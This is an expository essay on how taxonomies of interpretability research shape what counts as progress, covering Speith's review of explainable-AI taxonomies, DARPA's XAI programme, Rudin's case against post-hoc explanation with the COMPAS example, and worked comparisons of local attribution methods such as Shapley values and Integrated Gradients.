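# How classifications of interpretability research affect what counts as progress

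## Interpretability research and the ways it has been classified

Interpretability research aims to explain how a trained AI model works or why it gave a certain output. It is needed because engineers today write a training procedure that produces the rules a model follows, instead of writing those rules themselves. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

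Interpretability research goes by several names. Many researchers call it "explainable AI", a term that, according to *XAIR* (2023), van Lent and colleagues coined in 2004 for a system that could explain the behaviour of computer-controlled characters in simulation games. Other strands developed in computer vision and language processing, and later among people worried about AI safety. By the early 2020s hundreds of new papers came out every year, and researchers sorted the methods into named categories to keep track of them. Much of the time, such a classification, or taxonomy, only organises the literature. But its categories can also be used in a funding call, a benchmark or a conference programme, where they may affect what counts as progress.

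### Inside a model that refuses a loan

Suppose a lender uses a neural network to decide on loans. The network receives a list of numbers about the applicant, such as income, the size of the loan and its duration in months. These are its input features. A unit in the first layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. Written out, the unit computes

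a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the x's are the input features, the w's the weights, b a constant and σ the fixed function. The result, a, is an activation. Units in the next layer do the same with the activations of the first, and so on until the last layer yields a single number, the risk score. If the score exceeds the lender's threshold, the applicant gets a refusal. Once training ends, the weights stay the same for every applicant, while the activations are new each time. Larger models also have bigger building blocks, or components, such as the "attention heads" with which a language model moves information from one word to another.

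None of this explains why the network refused a loan. The program that runs the network is short, and much the same program could sort photographs if it had different weights. What the network has learned about lending is in its weights. Training adjusted them gradually to reduce errors on past loans, and no engineer chose any of them for a reason. The lender can print out all the weights, but Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, points out that a network can be transparent in this sense and still be far from understandable. Looking at the units one by one doesn't help much, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

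Researchers use interpretability methods to produce something a person can read, most familiarly a reason for a single decision. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) contains a refusal letter for one applicant from the German Credit data, a standard set of loan records. The model put the risk at 70%, above the threshold of 25%. A feature attribution method scored how much each input feature contributed to that output, and a language model turned the scores into prose. The loan's long duration counted most against the applicant, while the credit history counted in their favour, and the letter ends with advice to request a term closer to 18 months. This explanation relates the model's inputs to its output but doesn't describe what the network computed in between.

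In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) examined a model's internal activations as well as its decisions. They gave 1,500 paired mortgage applications to Gemma-3-12B, an open language model from Google with 48 layers. The applications in each pair matched in income, credit score and every other relevant respect, except that one applicant's name was typical of Black Americans and the other's of White Americans. The model approved both groups at the same rate, so an auditor who saw only the decisions would have found no disparity. Tripathy and Buckmann then recorded the activations at the last position of each prompt, where the decision forms, and averaged the difference between the two groups. The size of that difference grew from zero in the first layers to about 1,200 just before the end of the model.

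There are two quite different things one can do with activations like these. One is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen property from them, here the group that the name suggests. A successful probe shows that the information is present. It doesn't show that the model uses it, a point on which Barez and colleagues insist. For that, researchers need a causal intervention: they change or remove an activation and observe how the output changes. Tripathy and Buckmann took the average difference μ and added it to the activations h of individual applications,

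h′ = h + αμ,

where α sets the strength of the push. A vector used in this way is a steering vector. At the sensitive middle layers it reversed nearly all the decisions, though only in one direction. In Gemma, pushing applications with White-associated names towards the Black average had a strong effect and the opposite push had little, while in another model, Qwen2.5, the asymmetry ran the other way round. One should read this with some care, since the values of α ran from 5 to 40, so the pushes were many times larger than the natural difference. The experiment shows that this direction in the activations *can* change a mortgage decision. At its natural size it apparently did not, because the approval rates were equal.

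A fuller explanation would identify the circuit, the group of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Here, that computation is picking up the name, carrying the information along and letting it affect the decision. Tripathy and Buckmann did not identify the circuit. They tried to trace the difference to particular internal features, which are concepts that the model represents in its activations, but could not. For this they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few such features.

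### Six questions to sort by

The refusal letter and the mortgage experiment are both post-hoc, because they explain a model that was already trained. The lender could instead have built a model that people can follow from the start, such as a small decision tree, which the literature calls ante-hoc. Whether lenders should do so has long been disputed. The distinction between the two categories is not firm. Speith notes that a decision tree with enough branches also becomes a black box and then needs post-hoc methods.

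Explanations can also be classified by how much of a model's behaviour they cover. A local explanation covers one output, while a global explanation covers the model as a whole, as in "This model penalises long loans". *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2023) ties each type to a typical question, roughly "why this decision?" for local explanations and "how does the model reach its conclusions?" for global ones. Some surveys add a middle category for explanations that cover a class of cases.

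Explanations also differ in level. One person may describe the loan model by the rule it approximates, another by the steps through which it combines income and duration, and a third by the weights and components that carry out those steps. All three descriptions can be true at once, even when people argue about which is the real explanation. The best-known scheme for distinguishing such levels comes from the neuroscientist David Marr.

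Sorting by evidence is newer, or at least newly popular. Barez and colleagues arrange the main families of methods along a line from correlation to cause. Behavioural tests establish what a model does, and attribution and probing locate relevant information. Mechanistic methods, which study the internal computation through interventions, support the strongest claims but require the most resources. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) also grades methods by evidence, but proposes a different scale with five tiers. These begin with accuracy and relevance to the task, followed by review by independent experts, stability under small changes and success across many datasets. The top tier requires a new experiment, designed using the explanation, that confirms it. Sanchez and Yu's gold standard is the iterative random forest, which finds interactions between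 variables using ensembles of decision trees rather than neural networks. Biologists have used it to study fruit-fly embryos and heart disease. Sanchez and Yu acknowledge that work on this method inspired the tiers, so its high rating is unsurprising. A causal intervention on a single model ranks near the top of Barez and colleagues' scale but may not rank high on Sanchez and Yu's.

Some labels for interpretability work classify researchers more than methods. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word "mechanistic", two technical and two cultural. Calling a paper "mechanistic" may therefore describe its technique or the research community its authors belong to.

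Finally, interpretability research can be classified by its purpose. Barez and colleagues distinguish six "orientations". Some researchers want tools that help with safety soon, and others want a complete account of a model's computation. A third group studies training to understand how abilities develop, and a fourth studies it to predict and shape them. A fifth trains models to explain themselves. The sixth automates the analysis, which is arguably more a means than a goal. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) recommends that researchers name a problem, an audience and a decision that the result would make possible. The evidence a study needs also depends on its purpose. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), describing a model, predicting its behaviour on new inputs and controlling it are different queries, and evidence that settles one may not settle the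 others.

### Speith's review of eleven taxonomies

In 2022 Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contained or discussed a taxonomy of explainable AI methods. They shared only a few distinctions: ante-hoc or post-hoc, local or global, and whether a method works on any model or only on certain types. Beyond these, he found four different approaches to classifying the methods.

Samek and Müller (2019) classified methods by functioning, meaning how a method gets information out of the model. For example, a method may alter the inputs slightly and track the output, or it may use the network's inner structure. McDermid and colleagues (2021) classified methods by result, which could be scores for input features, a simpler stand-in model, or typical examples. Five papers took what Speith calls the conceptual approach and described each method on several separate dimensions. One of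 these, by Sokol and Flach, used more than thirty. The other four papers, including Belle and Papantonis (2021) and Angelov and colleagues (2021), combined these approaches in one tree. Its lowest level listed simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation as if a method could be only one of them. Speith observes that LIME, a popular method, plausibly belongs in all four.

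He then checked where the taxonomies had put some well-known methods.

| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | surrogate model | explanation by simplification | feature importance, perturbation-based | explaining with surrogates |
| TCAV | concept model | – | – | meta-explanation |
| DeepLIFT | – | feature relevance | feature importance, perturbation-based | leveraging structure |
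| Integrated Gradients | – | feature relevance | feature importance, gradient-based | explaining with local perturbations |
| Counterfactual explanations | – | local explanation | example-based | – |

The row for TCAV is more worrying than the row for LIME. LIME varies an applicant's data many times, fits a simple model to the network's outputs and reads scores for the input features off that simple model. "Surrogate" and "simplification" are two names for the same step, and "feature importance" describes the result. So LIME appears under three names, but nobody disagrees about what it does. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, matters to a class, such as zebras. One paper classified it by what it is about and another as a method that aggregates other explanations, and these categories have nothing in common.

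McDermid and colleagues classify DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients as gradient-based. Samek and Müller do the reverse, grouping Integrated Gradients with perturbation methods and DeepLIFT with methods that exploit the network's structure, as gradient methods typically do. The two schemes probably differ because both methods compare the real input with a reference input and also use the inside of the network, so either feature can be the basis for classifying them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy, lists the two among the methods with a known reduction between them, which means both older schemes separated closely related methods.

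Speith argues that disagreement among taxonomies may give newcomers a false picture of the field. This is plausible, but he did not test it on newcomers. He acknowledges that his review was not systematic, and two of the four approaches he identifies are based on one paper each. He considers some disagreement natural in a young field whose taxonomies serve different readers, but he was struck by how much there was and that it extended to the top-level categories. He proposes three remedies: a combined taxonomy in which a method may carry several labels, a searchable database of methods, and a decision tree to help people choose among them.

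Later surveys have gone in several of these directions. Schwalbe and Finzel read more than 50 surveys and merged their terms into one large taxonomy. *XAIR* repeats Speith's judgement that the field is too broad for any single useful taxonomy, and arranges 227 articles by the steps of software development, from requirements to deployment. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) takes up his complaint about misleading names and offers a graph that readers can navigate by need. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) replace the tree with tags on four dimensions (intent, object, presentation and methodology) and let most of the tags overlap.

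Merging terms resolves LIME's three names, and overlapping tags accommodate categories wrongly presented as mutually exclusive. Neither would have settled the disagreement over DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, which required writing both methods in the same notation. *GFGE* (2026) reports that most work on explanation methods is still organised by a small set of old distinctions, such as post-hoc and local. It adds that richer frameworks exist but do not require a record of how a piece of evidence became the explanation someone received.

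### How a classification could change the research

A classification affects interpretability research only if it changes what researchers, reviewers or funders do. It would likely do this by determining how success is measured, which methods people compare, or who reads, reviews and funds whose work.

LIME shows how the measure can follow from the label. Call it a surrogate model, and the natural test is how closely the simple model matches the network for applicants like this one. Call it feature importance, and the natural test is to blank out the top-scoring inputs and see whether the refusal goes away. These tests need not agree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study the problem for explanations of single decisions. Let s(x) be the model's score for refusing applicant x, and let R be the inputs that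 an explanation names as decisive. Two common measures are

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept),

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed).

A good explanation of a loan refusal has low sufficiency, because the named inputs alone produce the refusal, and high comprehensiveness, because the model no longer refuses without them. A model might refuse anyone with a low income *or* a long loan. For an applicant with both, an explanation that names only the long loan gets a perfect sufficiency score, since a long loan is enough for a refusal, but it scores zero on comprehensiveness, since the low income would have led to a refusal anyway.

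Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third that checks attribution scores against actual changes in output, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The proof does not establish how common such reversals are, but their existence means that the choice of measure matters. In lending, that choice has legal weight. US creditors must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that this requirement applies even when a creditor's model is opaque. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that a US bank had proposed for selecting these reasons and found that the legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices but not others.

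Classifications also affect which methods researchers compare. Wan and colleagues remark that fixing the intent, the object and the presentation largely determines the choice of technique. This helps practitioners, but it leaves out methods from other categories that might answer the same practical question better. A bank that wants to rule out racial bias could compare approval rates, train a probe or try a steering vector. In the mortgage experiment, approval rates showed no bias but steering did, and comparing only behavioural tests would have missed this. The opposite mistake is to rank methods that answer different questions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends that researchers state exactly which causal quantity they want to know before they pick a method, which would expose many such mismatches early.

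Interpretability research is also divided by community. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recounts that much early mechanistic research appeared on blogs and forums, and that researchers in language processing, who were building their own interpretability community, mostly did not know of it. Barez and colleagues describe a similar gap between language and vision, where groups with related questions and sometimes the same techniques worked as if in separate fields. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term "boundary-work" for drawing such boundaries, and its own definition of mechanistic interpretability excludes concept-based interpretability. Such a definition may be philosophically sound, but if reviewers or funders adopt it, it also determines whose papers they consider relevant.

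A scheme that did all of this at once would come close to a paradigm in the sense of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm is the shared set of concepts, methods and standards by which a field judges its work. Researchers who share one do what Kuhn called normal science. They solve puzzles without debating the field's foundations, because they agree on what a solution looks like. Without a paradigm, rival schools argue from their own starting points. Followers of competing paradigms find it hard to settle their disagreements by results, since each side judges results by its own standards.

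*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) suggests that mechanistic interpretability has begun to become a field of this kind, with survey papers, a conference workshop and principles that many of its members accept. But Barez and colleagues, in a survey from a year and a half later, find that researchers still use "concept", "feature" and "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently, and that what counts as a successful result remains open. That sounds more like Kuhn's rival schools. In any case, a taxonomy is much weaker than a paradigm, because anyone can use its categories without accepting any standards.

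A resemblance between a set of categories and later research proves very little, because surveys describe existing research and so will resemble it. To show that a classification steered research, one would want evidence that its categories were in circulation before funding or methods shifted. The taxonomies in Speith's review do not meet this condition for the methods in the table. LIME dates from 2016, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients from 2017, and TCAV from 2018, all before the first of those taxonomies. At most, the taxonomies influenced which of these methods people adopted later.

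The wording of calls for proposals, review forms and benchmarks is better evidence. If one of these repeats the categories, and work that falls outside them becomes ineligible or goes unscored, then the classification has had an identifiable effect. Even so, researchers have to rule out other causes that might have produced the same shift, such as a new type of model, cheaper computing, a striking result that everyone wanted to follow up, or the law. In lending, for example, US rules require specific reasons for each refusal, so American lenders would want local explanations even if no survey had ever used the word "local". One way to separate the law's effect from the classification's would be to check whether local methods are just as dominant in uses of AI where no such rule applies.

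## The DARPA programme and the choice between explaining opaque models and building clear ones

In August 2016 a call for proposals appeared with a classification of methods written into it. It came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious early-stage research for the US military and wanted AI systems that could explain their decisions to the people using them. The call, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), gave three strategies for getting there:

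- **Deep explanation** changes how a neural network is built or trained, so that it learns features people can recognise, or adds a second network that puts the first one's decisions into words.
- **Interpretable models** are a different kind of model altogether, with a structure that people can read.
- **Model induction** leaves the original model alone and infers a simpler stand-in from its inputs and outputs. DARPA's example was LIME.

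A lender with an opaque neural network for loan decisions could take any of the three approaches. It could retrain the network so that some unit tracks debt relative to income, replace the network with a short list of rules, or keep the network and use LIME to explain each refusal.

The three strategies only partly match the older distinction between ante-hoc and post-hoc methods. Interpretable models are ante-hoc and model induction is post-hoc, but deep explanation includes both. A network trained to have readable features is ante-hoc, while a second network that writes captions for the first is post-hoc. So we can't tell from the number of projects under "deep explanation" how many of them set out to explain opaque models.

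### Eleven teams and four years

Proposals were due on 1 November 2016, and work began in May 2017. DARPA planned 18 months of demonstrations on problems the teams chose, followed by 30 months of comparison on common problems.

The programme manager, David Gunning, briefed applicants the day after the call came out. In his slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), he told them to expect 8 to 12 development teams, each costing about $800,000 to $2 million a year, and one further team to study the psychology of explanation. DARPA chose eleven development teams. At Gunning's rates, they would have cost an estimated $35 million to $88 million over four years, though this is not an official budget. The awards reported in the press are towards the top of his range. Oregon State University received $6.5 million (*OSU Gets $6.5M DARPA Grant for AI Research*, 2017), and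 the company Charles River Analytics received a four-year contract worth close to $8 million (Daigle, 2017, *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*).

Every development team had to deliver an explainable model and an interface that presented its explanations to an end user. DARPA had in mind intelligence analysts, who have to decide which items flagged by an algorithm in large amounts of video and other data deserve attention, and operators, who have to decide when to rely on an autonomous vehicle. The teams therefore worked on classifying multimedia data, controlling simulated autonomous systems, or both.

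In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe four conditions for the first evaluation experiments. People would do a task with the new system and its explanations, the same system without explanations, the same system with partial explanations, and a state-of-the-art system that could not explain itself. The evaluators wanted to know whether users liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do next, did the task better, and trusted the system when, and only when, they should. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator, and the first formal evaluations took place in autumn 2018.

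### The chart of accuracy against explainability

DARPA justified the whole portfolio by claiming in its call that there is "an inherent tension" between how well a model predicts and how well people can understand it. On this view, deep learning is often the most accurate method and the least explainable, while decision trees are easy to explain but less accurate. Gunning's slides showed this as a chart, with prediction accuracy on the vertical axis, explainability on the horizontal axis, and about fifteen labels for families of techniques. He then added the three strategies to the chart one by one, as ways to gain explainability while keeping accuracy high.

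If the chart is right that more accurate models are less clear, anyone who needs the best predictions has to accept an opaque model and can only explain it post hoc. Otherwise, many of those opaque models were unnecessary.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks they often were. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) reproduced the chart and called it fictional. It was not based on data, and its axes had no units. She also doubted that an honest version could be drawn, since it isn't clear which algorithms should represent each side. She asked whether it would be fair to compare a decision tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

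Rudin also objects that the chart compares several algorithms on one fixed dataset. In practice, though, analysts usually fit a model, look at what it has learned, correct any problems they notice in the data, and fit again. Clarity improves accuracy in such a project because it helps analysts find those problems. Rudin had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text trouble tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The large gains came from reading the models and reprocessing the data, and the most accurate predictors the team found were small models with meaningful features.

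This is one project, described by a participant, but the mechanism is believable. Rudin limits her claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as age, income or number of previous arrests. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, although she thinks researchers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy.

DARPA never presented the chart as a measurement. The explainability axis is labelled "notional" on Gunning's slides, and Gunning and Aha kept the word when they reprinted the chart in 2019. They also softened the claim a little, writing that there "seems to be" an inherent tension. But the assumption remains in the text of the call, where DARPA described interpretable models as worth pursuing even if their performance was less than optimal. The evaluation plan was a better answer to Rudin than the label,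 because it would collect the sort of data that the chart lacked. It required the evaluators to measure both the accuracy of each explainable model and the usefulness of its explanations against existing techniques.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example is about predicting whether a person will be arrested again. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS in decisions on bail and parole. It takes more than 130 factors, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. Rudin set it beside a model that fits in four lines:

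1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can apply this by hand. A man of 30 with three priors gets "no arrest", and with a fourth he gets "arrest". Anyone can also see grounds to object, as a defence lawyer immediately would, because a 19-year-old man with no record gets "arrest" for his age and sex.

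It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it in data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS searches for the rule list *f* that minimises

(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in *f*).

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, adding a fourth rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are so many possible rule lists that trying them all could take a modern laptop until the end of the universe, even on a fairly small dataset. CORELS uses theorems to rule out huge groups of lists at once, and it found the provably best list for these data in under a minute.

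Rudin reports that the two models are equally accurate, with similar rates of false positives and false negatives in Broward County. Neither is likely to be very accurate. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS on records from the same county and found it was right about 65% of the time, while a simple classifier that used only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time.

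The length of COMPAS also makes data-entry errors more likely. Rudin points out that people type in the answers, and that if they get 1% of the entries wrong, more than half of all forms will contain an error. With 130 entries and independent errors, the share would be 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

COMPAS also illustrates her case against post-hoc explanation. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that this doesn't follow. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear stand-in can give weight to race even if COMPAS never uses it. A stand-in may match a model's outputs quite well and still misrepresent how the model reaches them.

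She argues more generally that every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A user can't tell where the explanation is wrong. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten. This is a serious problem for LIME and other methods that build a stand-in for the model, but less so for methods that examine the network's own activations, because a description of one part of a computation can be incomplete without being false.

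I think the COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence about DARPA's chart than its fame suggests, because COMPAS, as Rudin herself says, is not a complicated machine learning model. Experts designed it from surveys, and going by its documentation, it would count as interpretable if the company published it. The comparison shows that the courts gained no accuracy from the model's secrecy. Showing that complexity doesn't improve accuracy requires comparing rule lists with models such as neural networks and random forests. For this, Rudin relies on other studies of reoffending, which found standard and interpretable methods about equally accurate.

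She drew two policy proposals from this. The stronger would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. The weaker would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even the weaker rule would replace the notional chart with measured results for each application.

### Large trees and language models

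One reply to Rudin is Speith's point that a large enough decision tree is also a black box. Zachary Lipton made a similar argument in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* in 2016. He separated transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model without necessarily revealing how it works. He divided transparency into three kinds, according to whether a person can step through the whole model in a reasonable time, understand each of its parts separately, or understand the algorithm that trained it. A list of three thousand rules lacks the first kind, even though each rule is readable. Lipton concluded that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

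Rudin's partial answer is to include size in what the algorithm minimises. Older tree algorithms add conditions one at a time and may end up with 200 where five would have been as accurate. Speith adds that a person may still be able to trace a single decision through a tree too large to grasp as a whole, so a model can have local clarity without global clarity. But neither point guarantees that a small, accurate model exists for a given problem. Rudin advises looking for one before giving up, and complains that belief in the trade-off has led many researchers not to try.

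The other reply, which is harder to answer, is that something like DARPA's trade-off does currently exist for language models. The systems that now write text and code are neural networks with billions of weights, and no rule list or scoring system performs nearly as well. Rudin's evidence gives no reason to expect one, because a court record has a few columns with obvious meanings, whereas the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Researchers have more recently tried to make the network itself clearer. OpenAI's weight-sparse models of 2025, for example, have most of their weights set to zero, but they are far less capable than the leading models.

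The performance gap between opaque and clear language models may not be inevitable. Companies have spent far more on training opaque models than anyone has spent on clear ones, and that alone would produce a gap. In 2022, Speith described the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as well known and put Rudin's dissent in a footnote. It would be more accurate to say that the trade-off is weak or absent for many problems with structured data but, so far, large for language.

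### What DARPA funded

If DARPA's categories steered money towards explaining opaque models, the effect should be visible in the list of funded teams. Gunning's (2017) programme update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, places six of the eleven teams under deep explanation and two under "model induction", with one team in both groups. An asterisk in the table marks a strategy inferred from the description of the team's work.

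| Team | Approach | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | extra networks that explain the first, and networks built from modules | deep explanation |
| SRI International | networks that show which evidence they attended to | deep explanation |
| Raytheon BBN | matching single neurons to concepts such as "wheel" | deep explanation |
| Oregon State | networks that explain the choices of game-playing programs | deep explanation |
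| PARC | neural networks combined with a model of human cognition | deep explanation |
| Charles River Analytics | experiments on a trained model to build a causal model of it | deep explanation and model induction |
| Rutgers | choosing the training examples that best explain a decision | model induction |
| Texas A&M | simple models that mimic a deep one | model induction* |
| UT Dallas | probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees | interpretable models* |
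| UCLA | readable graphs of parts and causes, combined with deep networks | interpretable models and deep explanation* |
| Carnegie Mellon | agents that are explainable by design, and explanations of opaque agents | interpretable models and model induction* |

Only UT Dallas worked mainly on readable models outside deep learning, though UCLA and Carnegie Mellon devoted part of their work to them. No team's summary mentions rule lists like the one CORELS produced. This looks like the imbalance Rudin complained about, although some of the Berkeley team's networks were also meant to be understandable by construction.

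The categories themselves are unlikely to have caused it. DARPA offered them as illustrations and told applicants that they could combine the strategies or propose "something completely different". The classification also included clear models. DARPA's first example of an interpretable model was Bayesian Rule Lists, a method that Rudin had helped to develop.

The text around the categories was less neutral. DARPA wrote that because deep learning was so prominent, the programme should pursue *several* approaches to explaining it. For the other two strategies, it wrote only that the programme should *also* pursue promising techniques. An applicant would have understood that most of the places were for work on explaining deep learning.

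The test problems probably mattered even more. Deep learning was already far ahead on video, images and simulated vehicles, and even Rudin finds interpretability harder to define in these areas. If DARPA had asked for help with bail decisions or loan applications, rule lists would have been strong competitors under the same three headings. DARPA chose the problems based on what the Department of Defense needed.

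Existing research may well have influenced DARPA's categories, too. Several people whose papers DARPA cited as examples in the call had begun their lines of research before DARPA categorised them, and later worked on funded teams. Trevor Darrell, a co-author of the paper on networks that generate explanations, led the Berkeley team. Song-Chun Zhu, whose work on visual grammars DARPA cited under interpretable models, led the UCLA team, and David Jensen, cited there for causal models, joined the Charles River team.

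Later publications fit this reading. Gunning and Aha cite papers by the teams from 2017 and 2018, including Charles River's on causal explanations of neural networks, Texas A&M's on explaining network predictions and Rutgers's on teaching by example. Each continues the approach its team was funded for. The programme is also unlikely to have created the demand for post-hoc methods, since LIME was already available for DARPA to cite. The programme may well have made the subject bigger and better known, but that would be an effect of its funding, not of the three categories.

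DARPA's published accounts of the programme list the teams and their approaches, but not the size of each award or the proposals it rejected. Readers can therefore count the teams pursuing each strategy, but can't tell how much money each strategy received. They also can't tell whether DARPA passed over proposals for clear models or received few of them. Rudin's own explanation somewhat favours the second possibility, because she observes that universities now train researchers in deep learning and not in interpretable methods.

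The call's requirement that each development team build explanations for an end user restricted applicants much more than the three strategies did. DARPA stated that it was most interested in research directly related to that problem. Gunning and Aha explain that the agency chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because of this focus on end users, as it wanted to draw on the psychology of explanation. A group that wanted to reverse engineer a network to find out how it worked, without an end user in mind, would have had a poor chance of becoming one of the eleven teams and would have needed other funding, such as the philanthropic grants that came later.

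## Local and global explanations

The end users DARPA had in mind mostly needed to understand one decision at a time, such as why a system flagged a particular video, which requires a local explanation rather than a global one. The distinction is easy to apply, but "local" refers only to how many outputs a method covers, not to what it measures. People have often compared local methods as if they all measured the same thing.

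### Three sets of scores for one refusal

Suppose a lender looks at two warning signs, the length of the loan (x₁) and the applicant's existing debt (x₂), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's risk score is the worse of the two:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂).

One applicant has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.9, so the score is 1. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. To divide the score between the two warning signs, we need a baseline to compare the applicant with. Here the baseline is (0, 0), an applicant with no warning signs and a score of 0.

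Gradient times input is one of the methods that require the least computation. It multiplies each input by its gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to that input. Loan length is the larger input, so raising it by 0.01 raises the score by 0.01, and its slope is 1. A small change in debt doesn't affect the score, so its slope is 0. The method therefore gives 1 × 1 = 1 for loan length and 0 × 0.9 = 0 for debt.

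Another method removes one input at a time by setting it to its baseline value. Without the long loan, the score is max(0, 0.9) = 0.9, a drop of 0.1. Without the debt, it is max(1, 0) = 1, so there is no drop. The drops add up to only 0.1, much less than the full score of 1, because either input alone gives a score of at least 0.9.

Shapley values divide up the whole score. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the d inputs, which form the set N, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in the set S have their real values and the rest have their baseline values. Input i receives

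φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the amount that i adds when it joins S. The first is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before i. Two inputs can arrive in only two orders. If loan length comes first, it adds 1 and debt then adds nothing. If debt comes first, it adds 0.9 and loan length adds the remaining 0.1. The averages are

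φ₁ = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55,

φ₂ = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.45.

The German Credit data has twenty features, so an exact calculation would need v for over a million sets of features. SHAP, a popular family of methods, therefore usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of these sets, although it has a fast exact version for decision trees.

| Method | Loan length | Debt | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
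| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | Which inputs does the score follow for very small changes, scaled by the size of the input? |
| Removing one input | 0.1 | 0 | How far would the score fall if this sign disappeared and the other stayed? |
| Shapley values | 0.55 | 0.45 | What is each sign's share of the total, averaged over the orders in which they could appear? |

The applicant probably wants to know how to get the loan, which requires bringing *both* signs down to 0.5. None of these scores is a mistake, but the applicant couldn't learn this from any of them. Someone who read "1 and 0" and shortened the loan would get a second refusal.

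LIME can produce either of the last two rows. Suppose that it varies the applicant's data by switching inputs to the baseline, and that its simple model is a linear one, fitted with more weight on variants that resemble the real applicant. If each switched-off input multiplies a variant's weight by w, a number between 0 and 1, and we leave aside LIME's penalty for complicated models, the scores work out as

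1 − 0.9/(1 + w) for loan length, and 0.9w/(1 + w) for debt.

If w is 1, these are the Shapley values. As w approaches 0, they approach 0.1 and 0, which are the drops from removing each input on its own. So what LIME measures depends on a single setting.

Using the same baseline doesn't guarantee agreement either. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the real input. This corrects a weakness of plain gradients, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* illustrates with the function 1 − e^(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises by 0.993, but by x = 1 the curve has flattened to a slope of only 0.034. In the loan example, averaging changes nothing, because loan length is the larger sign all along the line, and the scores are again 1 and 0. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values share a baseline and both distribute the full score, yet they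 disagree about debt because Integrated Gradients moves both signs up together, while the Shapley calculation moves them one at a time.

### The same model across all applicants

A global summary has to be computed over a population. Suppose that among all applicants both signs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average score is then 2/3, and the average Shapley value of each sign is 1/3. The two signs therefore matter equally across all applicants, but knowing this doesn't help the applicant above. The result also depends on who applies. If the lender attracted only people whose debts were a worse sign than their loan length, debt would rank first, even though the model had not changed.

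Global methods can also differ in what they measure. SAGE, a global relative of SHAP, divides the model's accuracy among its features instead of dividing its output. If debt did not predict who fails to repay, its SAGE score could be zero or negative, while its average Shapley value would still be 1/3.

A global explanation can also be a rule. "The score is the worse of the two signs" describes this model completely, and an applicant can use it to work out what to change. People use scores because few models that need explaining can be described so briefly.

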